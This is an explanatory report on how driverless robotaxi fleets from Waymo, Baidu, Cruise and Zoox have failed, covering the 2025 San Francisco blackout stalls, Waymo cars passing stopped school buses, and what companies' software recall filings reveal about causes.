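A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car would sometimes also request confirmation from remote assistance that it was safe to proceed, and wait for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company added this check as a precaution during its early deployment, and that it had worked well in smaller power cuts. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so most crossings evidently went well.

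According to the company's later filing with the utilities commission (Waymo, 2026), 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual volume. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and started parking the cars or calling them back to its depots. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car, which some accounts misreport as 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving off by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews moved the car by hand.

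Queueing theory shows how a harmless check can stop a fleet. Let *N* be the number of cars on the road, *c* the number of requests remote staff can answer per minute, and *T* the number of minutes a car drives between requests. The cars make *N*/*T* requests a minute, and the staff keep up as long as that is less than *c*. If it is more, a queue grows until the waiting slows new requests to *c* a minute. Each car then waits *W* = *N*/*c* − *T* minutes per request.

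Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet has 800 cars and its staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car makes a request every two hours, so the staff receive fewer than seven a minute and nobody waits long. In a power cut each car makes a request after every 20 minutes of driving. The staff need 40 minutes to answer one request from every car, so the wait settles at 20 minutes and half of the fleet is standing still at any given time.

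If the company doubles both its fleet and its staff, *N*/*c* and the wait stay the same, so the size of the fleet alone is not the problem. A company that hires enough staff for an ordinary day assumes its cars will run into difficulty at different times, but a power cut affects them all at once. If only one car had met a dark signal that evening, its request for confirmation would have held up traffic for a few seconds.

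Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Staff might therefore have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also writes that if a car waiting for remote assistance simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably a better classification than Level 4.

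### What the stoppage cost the city

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA warned that its staff had been too busy to record everything and that it could not easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The agency documented three cases that affected the fire department.

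The first crew to arrive at the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in. Waymo's backlog of requests cannot explain why the car stopped, because the surge came more than two hours later. Another Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A third fully blocked Grant Avenue and delayed a unit on its way to an active fire.

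The Grant Avenue case is the most troubling because the city already had a system meant to prevent it. Since 2023, its emergency department had been sending the companies electronic messages to keep their cars away from active fires. The department sent two that evening, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but the car still blocked the road. A dispatcher who phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly waiting. Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, they had called five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

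Waymo's cars continued to block streets after the company stopped offering rides. The largest number of reports came after that, between 6 and 8 p.m. In seven incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

Waymo disputes some of what people infer from these figures. It says that not all of the 1,593 stops involved traffic lights that were out, since the count may include waits in ordinary congestion, and that some of the cars it retrieved by hand were parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents. The time and place of each stop would easily settle the disagreement, but Waymo gave those details to the state in confidence.

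Much of the jam was a side effect in the narrow sense. The software could recognise a dark signal but had no information that a whole district had lost power. Waymo has since built a system for marking a blackout region, which gives the cars this information and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden surges.

### Rules, apologies and the Fourth of July

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that when the utilities commission questioned Waymo in January 2026, the company's representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" and declined to say how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the totals three weeks later but saw no safety or reliability issue that called for new rules. San Francisco asked the commission to require emergency plans that expand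 as a company's fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them.

At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the company would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it had per remote operator. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, testified that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* also describes an incident in Austin, Texas, the day before the hearing, when a stationary Waymo car forced an ambulance to reverse on its way to a mass shooting, with no power cut involved.

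Dozens of Waymo cars stalled again around San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. At one junction, a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one, and traffic backed up into the Presidio, a large park, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers gradually realised that the cars weren't going to move and overtook them. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, described to KQED what he had seen happen in such lines: "if the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest turn into paperweights". Waiting behind a stationary car is sensible for any one of them, unless the car in front is running the same software and is waiting too.

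Waymo blamed extreme congestion and said its staff had worked quickly to clear the cars. The blackout marker would have helped little that night, since the trouble came from crowds and traffic. The fix made after December dealt with dark traffic signals, but a fleet can stop for many other reasons.

Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had championed the industry, then asked the state to make companies prove they can cope with major events before deploying cars there. The city cannot set such standards itself. One of its supervisors has proposed fining companies whose cars impede emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Nationally, NHTSA documented several cases of cars blocking ambulances and fire trucks and demanded urgent fixes from the companies, according to the OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving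 Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026).

### Wuhan: a hundred cars stop where they are

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, has a large fleet in Wuhan. Police there began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police said nobody was injured, though videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars.

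*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes passenger Lu Guanggu's account of his journey. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road, and a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. After half an hour, he heard a recorded voice give a "network issue" as the cause.

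Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a lost connection to Baidu's central system was a more likely cause than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary from a hundred days later, states the lost connection as fact and adds that it triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stopped each car where it was. This explanation is plausible, but neither Baidu nor the government had confirmed a cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

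If this account is right, the network failed, but the cars then did what Baidu had programmed them to do and stopped in their lanes. That may be tolerable when one car loses its signal on a quiet street. When a hundred cars do it at once on a city's main roads, they become a hazard, and the remote staff who might have moved them can't connect to them.

China's regulators reacted more strongly than California's. They stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and told local governments to review the industry's safety, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). Licensing resumed gradually after the review ended in late June. A draft national standard completed that month would require a car that loses communication or remote assistance to find a reasonable course of action using its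 own systems. Apollo Go was taking passengers again in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

### The parking lot that honked

A fleet of driverless cars can disrupt traffic without any malfunction. Riley Walz, a software engineer and prankster, got 50 people to order a Waymo at the same time, and the empty cars filled a San Francisco street for about ten minutes waiting for passengers who never came. Verstegen and colleagues list this among their six cases. Walz caused the jam on purpose, so it isn't a side effect by the usual definition, but customers leaving a concert could cause the same jam unintentionally.

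The same paper has the clearest example of a harm that only a fleet can cause. Waymo kept some of its San Francisco cars in a parking lot in front of apartment buildings. After the company issued an update meant to prevent collisions, the cars in the lot began honking at one another.

A short honk at a car that comes too close is good driving on a street, because it warns a person who can react. The lot held only other Waymo cars, all with the same new honking feature and all manoeuvring in a small space. Opportunities to honk also grow faster than the number of cars, since two cars form one pair that can come too close, while 20 cars form 190. An engineer who tested the update on one car among human drivers would have heard an occasional useful warning and had no reason to think of the neighbours.

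Waymo issued another update, and the honking in the lot stopped. The cars now drove to an adjacent cul-de-sac instead, where they honked repeatedly.

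## Why did Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, and did the repair work?

A Waymo update meant to prevent collisions started the honking in the parking lot. Another update, dated 20 August 2025, had a more dangerous result. Some of the company's cars stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, but then drove past it while children were still getting on or off. No collisions resulted. Waymo reported the problem fixed, but its cars kept passing stopped buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating the repair.

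When a school bus in the United States stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign from its left side. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and to remain stopped while the signals are on. The defect that Waymo reported concerns the requirement to remain stopped.

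### A feature meant to keep buses moving

Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer fills in for a recall. Waymo's software has features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, including public and school buses. These features are useful in a city like San Francisco, where stationary Waymo cars have blocked public transport.

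According to Waymo, these features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The August release then changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

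Waymo gave no formula, but the planner may have weighed the penalty for blocking a bus against the penalty for driving past it, as in the puddle example. If the probability of blocking is low, as it should be for a bus that has stopped on purpose, the car waits. A new prediction method that raises this probability can make the car pass instead, even if neither penalty changes. Engineers who checked the priority feature and the new predictions separately could have missed this, because the feature would have been unchanged and the predictions may well have been better on average.

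The software didn't account for the fact that a bus with its stop arm out isn't about to move, so a car in front of it isn't holding it up. The behaviour was a side effect in the narrow sense, because supplying that fact or giving enough weight to the stop signals would have prevented it. Waymo's update does roughly this by no longer ranking getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The case resembles that of the Cruise car that pulled over with a woman underneath it, where a feature for keeping the road clear also created a worse danger.

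All of this is Waymo's own explanation. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank, and federal investigators have not yet published a finding that confirms or contradicts the company.

### Fifty-six days

The table lists Waymo's account of its own actions, taken from the recall filing, alongside what other people saw and did. The latter comes from the same filing, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's first investigation (PE25013), and the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025).

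| Date in 2025 | Inside Waymo | Outside Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | The August release reaches most of the fleet | |
| 22 September | First known event of the defect | A Waymo car drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 25 September | | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Engineers identify the behaviour and write a fix | NHTSA opens its investigation on the 17th |
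| 30 October | A safety committee approves an early release of the fix | |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix goes out to all affected cars | Last of the 12 citations, on the 14th |
| 1 December | | Austin's school district releases its videos |
| 2 December | The company's Safety Board decides on a recall | |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles | |

Waymo found the first known event through field monitoring, its own search of fleet data. The car had slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then driven on before the stop arm retracted. It received no citation, so Waymo might never have learnt of the event without this search. The company only later recognised it as the first case of the defect. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses.

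That search was useful but slow for a fleet of this size. The last car received the fix 56 days after the first known event. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time.

NHTSA learnt of the problem from a television report. WXIA, an Atlanta station, had aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). When NHTSA opened its investigation, it listed that one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. Based on the fleet's mileage and its own discussions with Waymo, the agency added that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

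The Atlanta car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. Then it drove around the front of the bus, past the crossing control arm and close to children who were getting off, and continued along the bus's whole left side, past the extended stop sign. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said at the time that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and the stop sign were not visible, and that it had kept a safe distance from the children. The visibility explanation fits the start of the manoeuvre better than the end, when the car passed the sign.

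This explanation also differs from the one in the recall filing, which concerns priorities and does not mention hidden signals. The Atlanta event and Waymo's first known event both happened on 22 September, but Waymo did not say where its event took place, and the descriptions differ (one car slowed to 5 mph, the other stopped). If these were separate events, both explanations could be right, which would mean Waymo's cars had more than one fault in how they handled school buses.

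### Cameras on the buses

Austin's school district has cameras on its buses that record drivers who pass illegally, and it reports the violations to the police. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives this as the main reason so many reports came from Austin, while those from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see a violation. The same problem could go unrecorded in a city without cameras or witnesses.

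By late November the district had documented 19 passes since the school year began. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported an average of 1.5 violations a week. The district's lawyer wrote that one car had driven past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. On 1 December, after a twentieth citation, the district released its videos, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall the next day. The board had also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses.

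Waymo's figure of 12 citations is smaller because it counts only those the company linked to the August release. It leaves out at least seven of Austin's 19 passes, which led to no citation, had another cause, or came after the last date Waymo listed.

Other evidence suggests that the August release was only part of the problem. Waymo's engineers were investigating an *increased* rate of passing buses, so the earlier rate was presumably not zero. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, although Reuters later reported six. If any of those happened before the August release, the changed predictions cannot have caused them.

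In October, Waymo told reporters that it had already made improvements for school buses and planned more. Austin officials counted at least five more passes of stopped buses after the company assured them of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet, since Waymo sent it out in stages until 17 November. Koopman still counts two failed repairs.

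### A request to stay off the road

Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend its service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). On 24 November, Topka, an NHTSA official, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). When Waymo announced the recall, it said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

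The request was large, covering more than eight hours of the day, including both rush hours. But Waymo had options between a full suspension and no restriction. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers back in the cars during those hours, or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. As far as he knows, Waymo did neither. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

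Waymo had finished updating its cars more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so no car had to go to a garage or come off the road. But the filing legally made the November update an official remedy for a safety defect, and NHTSA can investigate whether such a remedy is adequate.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

Violations continued in December and January. The best-documented one was on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car received the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it, though the board marks the facts as preliminary.

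At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no median. An empty Waymo car coming the other way in the left lane was the first vehicle to stop.

Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car, still stopped, sent its remote assistance staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed.

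Waymo's recall does not account for this event. The car had stopped and stayed stopped, as the updated software was supposed to make it do, and it left only after a human gave it a wrong answer. The November update could have worked exactly as Waymo intended and still have had no power to prevent this. It may even have made such questions more common, because a car that no longer drives off to clear the way needs some other means of telling when it may leave. (Nobody has published evidence on that.)

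The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". The picture may have been poor or delayed, or the agent may have looked at the wrong part of it. Other vehicles were driving past the bus, so the agent may have thought it had finished loading. Calling the answer human error explains little until investigators establish what the agent could see and for how long.

The design of the exchange matters as much as the agent's mistake, since one word was enough to send the car past the bus. Imagine that the software puts the chance of active signals at 70 per cent before it asks, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. (Both figures are made up.) The probability that the signals are on in spite of a "No" is then

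0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.023,

or about one in 43. Those are bad odds for driving past a bus full of children when the alternative is to wait a little longer. If the car needed a "No" from two agents who made their mistakes independently, the chance would fall to about one in 4,200. Two people looking at the same blurred picture would not be independent, so the real gain would be smaller. The car could also have refused to move for as long as its own cameras detected a stop arm. Waymo has said that its software can reject an agent's advice, but on this occasion the car acted on it.

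During San Francisco's power cut, remote assistance did harm because the answers came too slowly. In Austin, the software had correctly stopped the car, but it then requested a human opinion, and the wrong answer overrode the stop.

Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or an agent may decide that a car can proceed. The letter defines the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the driving. That would include an agent's console in Michigan, so NHTSA could treat the agent's wrong answer as part of its investigation.

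Recognising the bus's signals may be a separate problem from the priority feature and the agent's reply. The wording of the prompt suggests the software could not tell whether the lights and arms were active. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions, according to The Verge (2026). He also said Waymo was evaluating each incident and had already added some further fixes to its software.

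### The other five vehicles

The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the stopped bus on East Oltorf Street. The NTSB describes the other five as passenger vehicles, presumably with people driving them. Four of them passed while the Waymo car was standing still, so it was briefly behaving better than the drivers around it. Austin's school district reported thousands of stop-arm violations during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

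Waymo's cars were therefore a small part of the danger to Austin's schoolchildren, and protecting the children also requires dealing with human drivers. This does not show that Waymo's cars were safer around buses, because there are far fewer of these cars than human-driven ones. A fair comparison would divide each group's illegal passes by the number of times its vehicles met a stopped bus.

The two sides make opposite claims about this rate. Peña said in December that the November updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area". Koopman says that, by rough calculations, Waymo's record is dramatically worse than that of human drivers, perhaps ten times worse. He doesn't give the calculation, and Waymo has not published the data behind its claim. In December, NHTSA told Waymo to provide the missing number, which is how many times each car had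 encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo also says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that is right, the figure covers driving in general and doesn't show how the cars behave near a school bus.

Human drivers' violations also do less to excuse Waymo's than they seem to, because fines affect human drivers differently. Koopman reports that only 2 per cent of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again, so the district's $300 fine evidently deters most people. Waymo's cars all use the same driving software, and they had received 20 citations in a little over three months, which would total $6,000 at that rate. Koopman argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and he proposes a points system that would similarly force a company to suspend operations.

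The last vehicle to pass the bus complicates the comparison further. It had been behind the Waymo car and went by only after the Waymo car moved. Its driver may have taken that as a sign that the road was open, or may simply have been stuck until then. Either way, the stopped Waymo car had been keeping one lane of traffic away from the children, and when it moved because of the wrong answer, the traffic behind it could pass too.

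### After the recall

Two days later, on 14 January, Austin's district reported another Waymo car passing a bus on a route for students with special needs. On 25 March, another Waymo car passed a bus while children were boarding. The NTSB added that event to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The board has released no detailed account of either event, so it is unclear whether they involved remote assistance, hidden signals, the old priority feature or something else. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

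NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 and announced it three days later. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces an earlier investigation, PE25013, now closed. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, 17 November 2025. NHTSA is investigating what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

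NHTSA has kept the numbers behind that majority confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's document, reports that the document lists eight citations from the Austin district but withholds Waymo's count and the total. The majority is odd because nearly all of the first 20 passes in Austin's public tally came before the remedy date. NHTSA must be either counting many unpublicized incidents, most likely from Waymo's own records, or leaving out many of Austin's.

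A majority of incidents after the fix shows that the repair did not end the problem. Whether the cars improved depends on the dates of the incidents and the number of school buses the cars encountered. The defective release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those weeks and 25 afterwards. If the later count runs to November 2026, it covers about 36 weeks of school, and the rate fell from 2.2 a week to 0.7. If it stops on 20 January 2026, the deadline for Waymo's answers to NHTSA, it covers another nine weeks, and the rate rose. The fleet also grew, and more cars meet more buses, so incidents could become more frequent even if each car made fewer mistakes.

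Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* adds that the company promised to answer the agency's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

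If the claim about citations is accurate, several months of school without one would be a real improvement on the autumn of 2025, when Austin's cameras were recording about 1.5 violations a week. But part of that time was summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a witness, which many bus routes lack. The first known incident involving the defect, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation and is on record only because Waymo found it in its own data.

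## What do other software recalls reveal about causes?

Waymo, Cruise and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed at least 17 software recalls between 2022 and 2026, including the one involving school buses. The companies own their cars, so a recall usually means they send new software to the fleet and submit a form to NHTSA. These forms are among the best public evidence of why driverless cars misbehave, because a company has to describe both the defect and the remedy. They contain less information about how the defect got into the software.

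### What a company has to tell the regulator

*49 C.F.R. PART 573* requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect in its product to NHTSA within five working days of determining that the defect exists. The first report must identify the company and the product and describe the defect. Other details, such as the remedy, can follow in amended reports.

Videos and witnesses can show what a car did, but rarely why. A recall filing can help explain the cause because the company writing it has the car's own data. Companies are reluctant to admit faults to a regulator, so a specific admission in a filing deserves more trust than a specific excuse. The remedy is often the most useful part of a filing, because if a company changes how its software ranks two dangers, the old ranking was presumably wrong.

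But the company writes the filing and doesn't have to publish video or sensor data with it. The form has a field for the cause. Excluding the recall for the Cruise dragging, that field is blank or contains only "NR", for "not reported", in nine of 12 forms from the three companies. The nine include all six from Waymo, as well as Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*.

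Only Zoox filled in the field for the cause, and two of its three answers mostly repeat the defect. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns a crash in Las Vegas between an empty robotaxi and a passenger car. The defect arises at more than 40 mph, when another vehicle edges out of a driveway and then stops. Zoox gave the cause as "an inaccurately confident prediction" of what the other vehicle would do, which describes the error but doesn't explain why the prediction was so confident.

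The five-day deadline is also less strict than it sounds, because it starts only when the company decides that a safety defect exists. Waymo finished updating its fleet to avoid gates and chains on 26 December 2024. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), its Safety Board decided on a recall more than four months later, on 1 May 2025.

### Floodwater on a 40 mph road

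On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places this in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. The stated defect is that on faster roads they may slow down for such water but not stop.

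The case looks like the puddle that Saisubramanian and colleagues described, except that Waymo's software did represent the water but responded too weakly to it. Slowing down is a sensible compromise for many hazards, such as gravel or a child on the pavement. It helps much less with deep water, because the car still drives into it.

Waymo does not explain why the defect is limited to faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping is more dangerous there, since a driver behind may not expect a stationary car. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *L* the harm from driving into deep water, and *s* the harm from stopping. A planner that compares the two options stops only if *pL* is greater than *s*, which means *p* must be greater than *s*/*L*.

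Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 50 and *s* is 1 on a quiet street and 5 on a 40 mph road. The planner stops on the quiet street if the probability is above 2 per cent, but on the fast road only if it is above 10 per cent. If it estimates the probability at 6 per cent, it will stop on the quiet street but drive into the water on the fast road. If Waymo's planner works anything like this, the mistake could be in *L*, in *s*, or in the estimate of the water's depth.

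The same day, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its fleet away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These measures limit where and when the cars drive but don't change how they respond to water. The restrictions presumably wouldn't keep a car away from flooding caused by a burst water main on a dry day.

The filing of 6 May describes the final remedy as still in development. In its reply letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended one.

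### Between the cones

Waymo's cars also entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix that April, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th, after driving past ramp closure signs without recognising them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes these zones as planned in advance. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of freeway closures.

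On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction, driving between the cones that marked the closure of the next lane. According to Waymo, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. That wording leaves it unclear how many of the cars made each mistake, and Waymo does not name the other dangers.

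A planner could make the ranking mistake because a closed lane often has no traffic in it. If the software gives little weight to the cones, the lane can rank as the safest place to go when something else on the freeway is a threat. Workers may be further ahead in the lane, beyond what the car has detected. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to a video about a Bay Area couple who said their Waymo had sped through a construction zone with police following.

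NHTSA's letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes only cars that enter a closed zone and continue at speed. It leaves out the ranking mistake, which is the most informative part of the explanation in Waymo's filing.

Waymo's amendments made the filing more informative. In the 17 June version, Waymo wrote that the remedy would "enhance Waymo AVs performance in and around freeway construction zones". The 2 July version lists three software changes: the cars recognise construction zones better, rank them higher relative to other freeway hazards, and slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Slowing down is useful because the software doesn't have to be certain that the car is in a construction zone. Waymo also added operational measures to identify planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a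 car that has entered a zone.

Waymo began returning its driverless cars to freeways on 25 June, and all of them had the new software by 29 June. In the autumn, its cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of a new recall (26E086) on the car site AutoSpies, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. According to Engadget, one car had tried to get around a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic.

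Waymo then halted freeway driving across the United States and said it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Either the June remedy was incomplete or the new incidents have a different cause. Waymo attributes them to unusual circumstances, but that doesn't show which explanation is correct.

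### Unfamiliar objects

Waymo's earlier recalls mostly concern objects that a human driver would easily have avoided. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup's wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

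Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare". That may be true of tow trucks in general, but the two collisions were not independent events, because both cars had the same software. (The filing is also a reminder to check details, since it dates the Safety Board's decision to February 2023, ten months before the crash.)

In May 2024, a Waymo car pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for this to happen. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driving surface. The software had given the pole a "low damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

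Waymo does not define the damage score, which presumably estimates how bad it would be to hit an object. Planners need such an estimate to avoid braking as hard for a paper bag as for a wall. A blog post, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), speculates that the car could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble and that the fault appeared only when it pulled over. The post also objects that Waymo has not explained how a low score for utility poles could get through peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo changed both the software and the map, so the filing doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

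The recall for gates and chains covers at least 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA cited seven of them when it began investigating, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Waymo attributed the collisions to either how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, which covers most of what driving software does. Waymo said it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA opened its investigation.

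Zoox had a similar problem with smoke. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The fire crew had not put out cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Zoox said the planned software update would enhance an "existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke, so the software could evidently already detect smoke to some extent.

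### Out of sight

Three of the recalls concern something the software detected and then lost sight of. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic told it to. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies. A human driver would know that an order to stop still applies when passing traffic hides the officer.

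In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible link. Cruise reported that the car had detected both sections as the bus pulled out in front of it, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late because its software calculated the rear section's motion as if the front were still moving forward and pulling it along.

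In May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox car in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then started to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) states that at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, the software might not detect a person lying in certain places right beside the car. Zoox paused its driverless fleet until the fix was in place. The incident came 19 months after a Cruise car dragged a woman whom its software had also lost track of.

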